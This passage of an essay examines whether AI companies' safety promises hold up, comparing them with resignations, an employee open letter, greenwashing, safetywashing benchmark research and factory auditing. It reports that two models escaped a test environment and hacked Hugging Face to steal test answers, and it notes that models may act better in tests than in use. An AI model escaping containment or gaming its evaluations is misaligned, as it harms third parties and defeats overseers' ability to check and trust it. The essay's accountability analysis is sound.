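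Anthropic is the most useful test, since it probably has more people worried about AI's risks in senior positions than any of its rivals. It wrote the first safety framework, and in 2025 it switched on burdensome protections when it wasn't sure it needed them. In February 2026, however, it dropped its commitment to pause. Insiders therefore seem to change what a company does, at least when the burden is bearable, but they have not yet shown that they can hold it to a promise that would let competitors get ahead.

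### The people who left

Resignations are some of the best evidence because people who leave have less reason to be tactful. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, and the company broke up the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, had left that spring after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for advanced AI, left in October, partly to publish more freely.

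Researchers then left Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. The researcher who resigned in September gave a similar warning.

Both sides can use these cases. People who resign in protest plainly haven't been co-opted, and their warnings carry weight because they saw the work from inside. But they left because they couldn't get what they wanted by staying. A resignation also removes the person who objected, and after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI spread their team's work around the company. If their departure hurt OpenAI, it may have done so mainly by helping a competitor, since Leike took his skills to Anthropic.

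Resignations are a biased sample too. Someone who quietly persuades a company to delay a release doesn't make the news, and neither does someone who stops objecting and stays for the money. We can't tell from a count of departures which is more common.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

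The signers didn't ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) interviewed someone who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause. According to Nolan, a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the signers wanted a third party that could hold everyone to the same rules.

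*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter with a rough count of signers at each company, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are small, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Leike, then at Anthropic. No xAI staff signed.

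OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so employees who signed it weren't defying either company, and their signatures don't prove that insiders have kept their independence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its employees, at least, were asking for something close to company policy. People like them may have shaped that policy, but the letter doesn't show whether they did.

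There are some signs of self-censorship. A 28 July copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though two of the largest employers supported the statement. They may have feared for their careers or just wanted to avoid abuse online. Others were blunt under their own names. Leo Gao and Micah Carroll both work at OpenAI. Gao wrote of a "deadly race", and Carroll said that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But none of the signers' comments that thezvi reprints criticises the signer's own employer. They blame the race, which spreads the responsibility across everyone involved.

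Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which assumes that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. thezvi agrees that the text understates the danger but thinks this was necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Both may be right. Selznick would have expected critics to moderate their language once they had something to lose, and the moderate version probably reached people who would have ignored a stronger one.

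One of them was Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, who backed the letter a week later. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) cites the warnings of "the people building them" and calls for clear, mandatory rules, which is more than the employees had requested. The insiders' most important advantage may be that politicians find it hard to dismiss a warning about a product from the people who make it.

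### A different charge: safety engineers displaced

This section has so far treated the AI safety community as the group at risk of co-optation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, accuse that community of doing the co-opting. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering, the discipline that deals with things like nuclear plants, and emptied it of meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

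Their history begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how likely a system is to hurt people, and left society, through its elected representatives and regulators, to decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. An engineer can then try to show that a particular plant, used in a particular way, stays below the limit. Starr thought that a society in which experts also set the limit was moving toward autocracy.

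AI companies use many of the same terms. They publish "safety cases", which in engineering are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and they do "red-teaming". But no public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so the companies choose their own thresholds. Khlaaf and West worry most about military use, where they think talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks has lowered the standards a new system would normally have to meet.

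Khlaaf and West are right about who sets the thresholds, and a reader who knows the word "safety" from aviation could easily assume that someone independent had checked. Their dismissal of existential risk is weaker. After models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, it's harder to call loss of control speculative. Starr's method also works best for a machine with a defined purpose and a record of failures, and a general-purpose model has neither. They would probably reply that nobody should put such a model in charge of anything dangerous, which is a strong answer for weapons and power grids.

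If they're right, absorbing safety experts who worry about superintelligence made it easier for AI companies to ignore those who certify reactors. Hiring the first group doesn't commit a company to the second group's standards.

### What an effective safety team needs

An outsider can't see whether a safety researcher has become less critical of the company, and the researcher may not know either. Outsiders can more easily find out what powers the researcher's team has.

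The most important power a safety team can have is a veto, but many teams only give advice. Under the framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, for example, a safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. Even a formal veto may fail the first time it is used. In November 2023, the board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Real power lay with the people the company couldn't operate without, which is what Selznick found in Tennessee. If a safety team has stopped or delayed a release against the wishes of the product side and its members have kept their jobs, that is better evidence of its power than any organisation chart.

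Budgets are easier to check, at least from inside the company. In AI the scarce resource is computing power, so a team that has plenty of staff but struggles to get computing power is weaker than it looks. The important facts are how much the team actually received and whether it kept its share when a product launch was running late.

It also matters whom the team reports to. The tobacco council had eminent scientific advisers, but lawyers chose the grants. Abdalla and Abdalla note that leaked documents showed Google researchers working on certain topics had to consult policy and public relations staff, and that managers told some of them to "strike a positive tone". A safety team that reports directly to the board can at least deliver bad news before people responsible for selling the product rewrite it.

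Freedom to publish lets outsiders check the work. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for making a weapon or a way around their own defences, but embarrassment is not a good reason to suppress a paper. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Either way, her colleagues learned that they could lose their jobs over such a paper. A team that has published unflattering results about its own company's models is probably more independent than one that publishes only on AI in general.

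Finally, staff need to be able to leave and say why. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, so their silence was not reliable evidence that they approved of it.

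## Social responsibility, greenwashing and safetywashing: when words and conduct part

A safety team's formal powers matter only if the company respects them. Sociologists have studied the gap between policy and practice since 1977, when John Meyer and Brian Rowan published an article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They noticed that American schools took great care over teaching certificates and curricula, but hardly anyone checked what happened in the classroom.

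Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation has to get its work done and also keep the approval of outsiders, who look for the right offices, plans and procedures. If those procedures don't suit the work, the organisation can adopt them formally and let its staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling works best if nobody inspects closely. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since a head teacher can sincerely believe in the curriculum and trust the teachers to follow it.

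Their kind of decoupling separates policy from practice. In factory auditing, researchers also find companies that follow their policies while the harm continues.

### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not make

Decoupling is hard to measure because companies rarely state in numbers what they will do under a policy. Share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares, are an exception. They return cash to shareholders and leave managers less to spend on expansion or perks. American investors in the 1980s wanted more control over managers, and many boards approved buyback plans. A plan sets the number of shares but no date, and the company might never buy any.

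*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) covers 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year, a company with a plan bought about 9% of the shares available under it. Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most of the directors had joined after the chief executive. They also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfulfilled, which suggests that directors learned from each other that they could do this without consequence.

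These effects were statistically clear but small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the share bought each year. Buybacks can also fall through for innocent reasons, such as an unexpected need for cash. A finance study described in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) found that companies sometimes, but rarely, announce buybacks they never plan to make. Most of the shortfall may therefore come from companies that meant to buy back at least some stock and then found better uses for the money.

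Investors rewarded the announcements anyway. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors had reacted badly to buyback plans until the mid-1980s, when beliefs about good management changed. In a related study, Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors later became more sceptical as unfulfilled plans accumulated. An investor who doubts a plan can still profit from the announcement if other investors like it. If professional investors with money at stake didn't check whether companies kept a numerical promise, the public seems unlikely to check vaguer ones.

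### Two pledges of social responsibility

Corporate social responsibility is the idea that companies owe something to workers, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000 to encourage this. A company joins when its chief executive signs a letter supporting the Compact's principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. Members report on their own progress, and the Compact doesn't verify the reports. For most of the Compact's first decade, a company could go four years without reporting before it was removed. Critics accuse members of "bluewashing", a term that refers to the UN's blue flag.

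Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, said it deliberately kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether members did learn. They studied 2,950 listed US companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010, using analysts' counts of each company's "strengths" and "concerns". A recycling programme or a human rights policy counts as a strength even if it achieves little. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour controversies among suppliers, which cost much more to fix than a programme or policy costs to adopt.

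They compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years. Members added programmes while their problems got worse. Members gained 1.45 standard deviations more in strengths than non-members, but also 0.71 more in concerns. When the comparison was limited to non-members of similar size and profits in the same sector, the differences were 0.89 and 0.36.

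Joining a discussion forum is unlikely to have made companies pollute more. Companies with more concerns were more likely to join, and some may have joined because they expected trouble. Analysts may also have scrutinised members more closely, and the result for concerns was weaker when Berliner and Prakash adjusted for this. But advocates of the Compact needed to show that membership led to costly improvements, and there is no sign that it did. In the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by contrast, members began to pollute less than non-members after outside monitoring started in 2005.

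The second pledge came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement committing their companies to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. It replaced a 22-year-old position that had put shareholders first.

For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita read more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They reasoned that a company that had changed its purpose would say so in its governance guidelines, which set out whose interests directors should serve. In the two years after the statement, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines. Only nine changed the wording on corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that put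 shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

Guidelines are weak evidence of how a company treats its cleaners, which could improve without any change in the wording. But *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) also found no evidence that signatories of the Business Roundtable's statement had behaved as it described. However, signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they had better ratings on emissions and human rights, though their ratings were already better when they signed. The Business Roundtable says that the best chief executives "have been running their companies in this way for a long time". If so, those chief executives weren't hypocrites, but the statement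 did little to change how they ran their companies.

### What counts as greenwashing

A company can mislead people with true statements, so the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of greenwash, as Rampton quotes it, is too narrow. It covers only "disinformation" that an organisation spreads to look environmentally responsible. Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* (2022) describes a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl warns that the figures come from a single hostile book, but the example is useful even if they are wrong, because the butterflies are real and the advertisements may still mislead viewers about what Chevron mostly does.

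A message is greenwashing if it leaves people with a better opinion of a company's environmental record than the full facts would. This definition doesn't require a false statement or an intention to deceive.

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell explained in 2011 why companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. In their model, a company can't lie about a result but can withhold it. If people knew that the company had measured everything, they would assume that any result it withheld was bad. But companies often haven't measured, so people can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or has no result to report.

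In a simplified version, suppose a company has two factories and knows that one is clean and the other dirty. People judge the company by how many clean factories they think it has. They know that companies have measured only half of their factories, and publish good results and hide bad ones. If half of all factories are clean, then out of 100 factories, companies will report the 25 they know to be clean. Of the 75 unreported factories, 25 are clean, so people give an unreported factory a one-in-three chance of being clean. If the company has a better reputation, so that people expect 90% of its factories to be clean, that chance rises to 45 in 55, or 82%.

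| What people expect before any report | Company publishes only the good result | Company publishes both | Company publishes neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of factories are clean | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 90% of factories are clean | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.64 |

In both rows, the company looks best if it publishes only the good result. Suppose campaigners investigate and punish companies they catch doing this. If the expected punishment is large enough, both companies will stop. The company with the average reputation will publish both results, because silence would make it look worse, while the company with the good reputation will publish neither. People would become a little more suspicious of silence once they expected this, but silence would still score about 1.55 for that company, well above the 1.00 for publishing both results.

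Lyon and Maxwell concluded that the threat of exposure can make some companies say less without doing any more. Nike similarly kept its next responsibility report from the public after California's supreme court allowed a lawsuit in 2002 claiming that the company's public defence of its labour record was false advertising.

The model also suggests that making companies measure would encourage honesty. If people knew that the company with the good reputation had measured 90% of its factories, its score for silence would fall to about 0.95, and honesty would become the better choice. The same should hold for AI. An outsider can infer little from a missing test result if the company might never have run the test, but much more if a law or contract required the test.

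### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

Climate targets are a good test of whether anyone checks that companies meet their targets, because they state a quantity and a year. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang), later published in *Nature Climate Change*, examined 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
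|---|---:|---:|
| Reported that they had met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Left no information about the outcome | 320 | 31% |

The airline Finnair is an example of the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2017 Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity to about 17% below its 2013 level by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention that target, but there were two new ones, for 2025 and 2045. Some AI companies have likewise edited their safety frameworks without announcing the changes.

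Even the companies that admitted to missing their targets did so quietly. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 16 of those reports used words like "missing" or "fail to achieve". No company issued a press release about its failure. The news media covered three of the 88 failures and none of the vanished targets. Share prices didn't move noticeably, and environmental scores didn't fall. When companies announced new targets, by contrast, they got wide coverage and credit from rating agencies.

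The press hardly covered the successes either, so it wasn't hiding failures in particular. The searches found 14 articles about the 633 companies that met their targets. Journalists seem to have lost interest in the outcome altogether, which is still a problem because a company then gets most of the credit on the day it makes the promise. Meeting a target also doesn't prove that a company made much effort, since the target may have been easy or a pandemic may have grounded its planes.

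Some companies did follow through on their emissions targets, however. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell on average, and fell further when the company gave more credible details. The companies with the worst reactions later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently could tell which companies would spend money on their promises, and didn't like it. A promise that hurts a company when it is announced is therefore a better sign of later action than one that everybody welcomes.

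### When hypocrisy gives critics something to use

In a 2013 article on what they called aspirational talk, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made the strongest case for tolerating some of this gap between words and conduct. They pointed out that a company that wants to change has to describe a future it hasn't reached. If critics punish every gap, managers will promise only what they already do. A public ideal can change what employees expect of their employer and give outsiders a standard to hold it to, so talk that is hypocritical now may lead to better conduct later.

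Critics tried to use the Business Roundtable's statement in this way. Fortune (2020) reported that Elizabeth Warren told companies to prove their sincerity by making the reforms in her Accountable Capitalism Act, while Bernie Sanders called the statement "empty words". Shareholders at 26 of the companies that signed filed more than forty proposals about carrying out the statement. According to Bebchuk and Tallarita, all 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing hadn't obliged them to change anything. The statement was so vague that the companies could interpret it however they liked.

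The Global Compact is a more hopeful case. Years of complaints about bluewashing embarrassed the Compact, which depended on the UN's good name, and Kell called it a "very risky business" in Deen's interview with him, *Q&A* (2010). The Compact shortened its reporting deadlines and expelled more of the companies that sent no reports. The improvement was small, since members still write their own reports, but critics won it by holding the Compact to its stated purpose. The lawsuit against Nike also used the company's own words, and Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group.

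AI companies' promises have had some of this effect. OpenAI's promise to give its safety team a fifth of its computing power made the team's later complaints about resources much more damaging. But besides a precise promise, critics need some power over the company, such as through a court or employees who could leave. The emissions targets were precise, and hundreds of them still disappeared without comment because nobody was waiting for the results.

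Bebchuk and Tallarita, however, worry that people who believe companies will reform themselves will put less effort into changing the law. The defence of aspirational talk is also hard to disprove without a deadline, because a company that has done nothing for ten years could still start later. The defence is much more convincing when the company says in advance what it will do and by when.

### Safetywashing

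Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" for the same behaviour in AI, although a commenter on the post had often heard AI ethics researchers use it in 2018. Scholl argued that as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to exaggerate their contribution to it. One new company planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would make AI more dangerous, but admitted knowing about it only from the company's website.

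A company can safetywash in less obvious ways. It can pick the definition of safety that is easiest to satisfy, or say "safety" when it mostly means that its chatbot is polite. It can feature a safety team in interviews but give it little power.

Some critics use "safetywashing" much more broadly. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that harm comes from the way software interacts with people and other systems, so work on the model alone gives only a "safety veneer". This resembles Khlaaf and West's complaint about safety engineering. Dobbe may be right, but if a company describes such work accurately, the disagreement is about technical method, and calling the work safetywashing wrongly accuses the company of bad faith.

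*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test part of the charge. Researchers use benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to measure whether a model is truthful, ethical or hard to misuse. If scores on a safety benchmark rise simply because models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models of the time on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put these scores on a common scale in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to find the weights, PC₁, that make a weighted sum of each model's scores capture as much of the variation between models as a single number can. This sum, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i, is the model's capability score, and it accounted for about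 71% of the variation.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order was identical, and −100% means it was reversed. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
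| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answer people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
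| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first four benchmarks in the table measured capability about as well as the tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The last two rows are more worrying in another way, because the more capable models did worse on them. A company could accurately report that its new model was more truthful than the old one and omit that it also had more knowledge of weapons.

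The formula used to measure calibration affects how closely the score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first gets 0.21 and the second 0.098. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right. Because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, an accurate model can be badly calibrated and still score well. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only a 20.1% correlation.

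This kind of mistake has appeared in company reports. Google DeepMind presented results from part of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues don't attribute all such cases to public relations. Some work gets called safety research because a well-known safety researcher did it, and some because the label helps win grants.

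A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark has nothing to do with safety. A medical chatbot that makes fewer false statements is safer for its patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues would say that this improvement was coming anyway, so safety researchers shouldn't take credit for it. That's a fair point about credit and research funding, but the patients benefit either way. Their figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped it would help research on supervising advanced AI, but most people would call it a science exam.

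The correlations also describe models that are more than two years old, and they can change. Ren and colleagues suspected that one older test of resistance to trick questions had measured something separate from capability in earlier models but no longer did. The lasting results are therefore their method, which anyone can repeat on current models, and their recommendation that every new safety benchmark come with its correlation with capability.

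*Safety Washing* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, that models may behave better in safety tests than in actual use. It describes five ways this can happen, with evidence from published results, and proposes an index for auditors. A benchmark score could be independent of capability, and so pass Ren and colleagues' test, but still be a poor guide to how a model will treat a real patient.

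### Good work that a company oversells

The definition of safetywashing is easy to apply to a company that does nothing and boasts about it, but harder to apply to useful work by sincere people. Scholl mentions hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably do a little good, and some hotel managers surely care about water, but they also save the hotel money on laundry and make it look greener than it is.

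Researchers at an AI company might find a way to increase the number of dangerous requests a model refuses by a third, and publish a careful paper that lists the attacks that still work. Suppose the marketing department then announces that the company has "solved misuse". The announcement is safetywashing because it will give customers and politicians a false idea of what the research achieved, even though the researchers are sincere. The research itself isn't safetywashing, because anyone who reads the paper will get an accurate idea of the results, and the false announcement doesn't make the work worthless.

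No one can measure how much a new training method reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so outsiders can only judge a company's claims about it against the evidence the company had at the time. By that standard, "this method blocked a third more attacks in our tests" is fine, but "this model is safe" usually isn't, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

Nearly every company exaggerates a bit, so the term "safetywashing" would mean little if it covered all of them. It seems best to keep it for exaggerations that could change somebody's decision, such as a hospital's choice to buy the model or a legislator's vote against a safety law. A company that corrects an error as prominently as it made the original claim, once someone points it out, probably made an honest mistake, but if it repeats the claim in its next advertisement, the sincerity of its researchers is no longer much of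 a defence.

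## Ethical sourcing: codes, audits and labels

In the 1990s campaigners accused well-known clothing and shoe brands, especially Nike, of selling goods made in sweatshops. Nike designed its shoes but paid suppliers, mostly in Asia, to make them. Critics found underpaid workers in Indonesia, child labour in Pakistan and Cambodia, and poor conditions in China and Vietnam. Nike's managers at first refused any responsibility, saying these people worked for someone else. In 1992 the company wrote a code of conduct that every supplier had to sign and post in the factory. The criticism continued, and in 1998 Phil Knight, Nike's co-founder, lamented that its product had "become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

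Nike then did much of what its critics had asked. It set minimum ages of 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, made its shoe suppliers adopt American standards for indoor air, and built a team of 90 people in 21 countries to check on suppliers. Nike's factories received many inspections, unlike the schools that Meyer and Rowan described.

A company can carry out its policy faithfully and still not solve the problem the policy was meant to address. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling and argue that it has become more common than the older gap between policy and practice. Outsiders now demand evidence that organisations do what they say, so organisations take on activities they can document, even where nobody knows whether they help. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves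 endlessly and divert money from their main goals. An AI company would have the same problem if it ran every test in its safety framework but the tests couldn't detect the danger.

By 2003 there were more than a thousand corporate codes of conduct, some with guides that specified exactly where a fire extinguisher should hang. Suppliers to several brands moved their extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming. Each auditor could truthfully record that the extinguishers were in the right place, although moving them made workers no safer.

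### What Nike's own records show

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used Nike's data on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Nike's most thorough inspection took 48 hours, spread over several days, and covered more than 80 items, such as hiring, pay and the treatment of workers. Full compliance with the code would score 100. The 575 factories with a score averaged 65 on their first inspection, and individual scores ranged from about 20 to 90.

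Nike had inspected 117 of these factories a second time, and their average score rose from 64 to 70. Nike's local compliance managers also graded each supplier from A to D, using everything they knew about it, and those grades fell more often than they rose. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 36% ended with a worse grade than they had started with, 22% with a better one and 42% with the same one.

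The inspection score relied heavily on documents, and Nike employees suggested to the researchers that factory managers may have learned to prepare their paperwork and coach their workers. Nike's local staff, by contrast, graded what they saw on the factory floor. These graders may also have become stricter, since Nike was demanding more of its suppliers over these years, so a factory that hadn't changed could have dropped from a B to a C. The grades therefore don't prove that conditions got worse, but they are hard to reconcile with a large improvement.

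Scores varied widely by region, averaging 77 for factories in the Americas and 58 for those in South Asia, and were higher in countries with stronger legal institutions. Smaller factories scored higher than large ones. Factories that sold a larger share of their output to Nike scored lower, which is odd if Nike's power over a supplier drove improvement. Locke and colleagues suggest that several brands pressing the same factory may achieve more than one brand alone.

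Factories that Nike's staff visited more often also scored higher, even when the analysis excluded visits by compliance staff. Locke and colleagues thought that Nike's production experts were helping suppliers plan their work, which reduced the need for overtime and freed money for wages. But Nike's experts may have spent more time at factories that were already well run. The fullest version of the analysis accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores.

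*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) tested the production explanation more directly. Nike had encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which cuts waste and gives workers more responsibility for catching defects. The study compared changes over time in more than 300 factories in 11 countries. Adopting lean methods went with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations of labour standards, mainly on wages and hours, but had no effect on health and safety. This makes sense because better planning reduces the need for overtime but gives a factory no added reason to install fire doors.

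These studies cover one company, which supplied the data itself, but other research is consistent with their findings. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* recounts that scholars first hoped private standards could work where unions and governments were weak, but later studies found that serious violations persisted.

### How an audit misses what it is looking for

Most brands hire outside firms to audit their suppliers rather than sending their own staff. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from clothing suppliers and brands. The interviewees described problems at every stage of the auditing process.

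A brand may appoint the auditor itself or let the supplier do it, in which case the supplier can shop around. The owner of one auditing firm said that suppliers ask for someone "flexible" and mention the 50 or 100 further audits that might follow. Auditors also compete on price, so a firm that wants three days in the factory will lose business to one that offers to finish in half a day.

Managers who know the date of an audit can prepare false wage records, unlock the fire exits and tell workers what to say, and some hire consultants who specialise in this. Workers have reason to go along with it, because a bad report may lead the brand to cancel its orders, so a worker who tells the truth about overtime could put everyone at the factory out of work.

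An auditor with a day or two to cover everything from wages to chemicals tends to check whatever management provides. In 2020 only 10% of 250 fashion brands reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers separately and found that 30% of respondents in Bangladesh had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Its audits there over the same period reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. The first figure is a share of workers and the second is a rate of audit findings, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

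An audit checklist may leave out the main danger. One large auditing firm's health and safety list had seven items on emergency preparation, five on fire, eight on the work floor and eight on toilets, but no heading for whether the building was sound. Two factories in Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi building that collapsed in 2013, had been audited under a widely used standard run by the Brussels organisation amfori, according to Human Rights Watch's *Decade After Rana Plaza, Safety Flaws Persist* (2023). Better-paid or more honest auditors would have been little help if nobody had asked them to examine the structure.

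Findings can also be dropped after the visit. An auditor in Myanmar submitted a report with more than 20 findings, and her supervisor cut them to nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found that a factory in Thailand was giving women pregnancy tests, but had to leave this out of the report and put it in an email. Audit reports are rarely public, so workers can't correct them and nobody can compare auditors.

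Auditors who agree to talk to a human rights group may be unusually disillusioned, and interviews can't establish how common these practices are. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill obtained 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large firm between 2004 and 2009. The firm had audited every factory at least twice, so they could compare different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between factories.

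| Circumstances of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | About 2% more |
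| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, so the effect of who pays is about half a violation, too small to explain how an auditor could overlook deadly hazards. But buyers in this sample nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and all the auditors worked for the same firm. The study therefore can't measure what happens when a supplier picks the most lenient firm it can find, which may matter far more. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also suggests that payment affects what auditors report.

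Teams with women may have an advantage partly because most factory workers were women, who auditors said talked more openly to other women. The result for unannounced visits is more surprising, given how many auditors complained about advance notice. Perhaps managers can hide enough violations while the auditor waits at the gate. Short and colleagues also found that the number of violations fell with each audit and was nearly three lower by the fourth. As with Nike's scores, this could mean that factories were improving or that their managers were getting better at passing audits.

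### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received certification under the SA8000 standard on 20 August 2012. The factory burned down on 11 September, killing more than 250 people.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* traces how the factory got the certificate. Social Accountability International, a non-profit, had written the standard. A related organisation accredited the firms that issued certificates, including the Italian company RINA, which certified Ali Enterprises. RINA never visited the factory but hired a local company, which the accrediting body had not approved, to inspect it in June and July.

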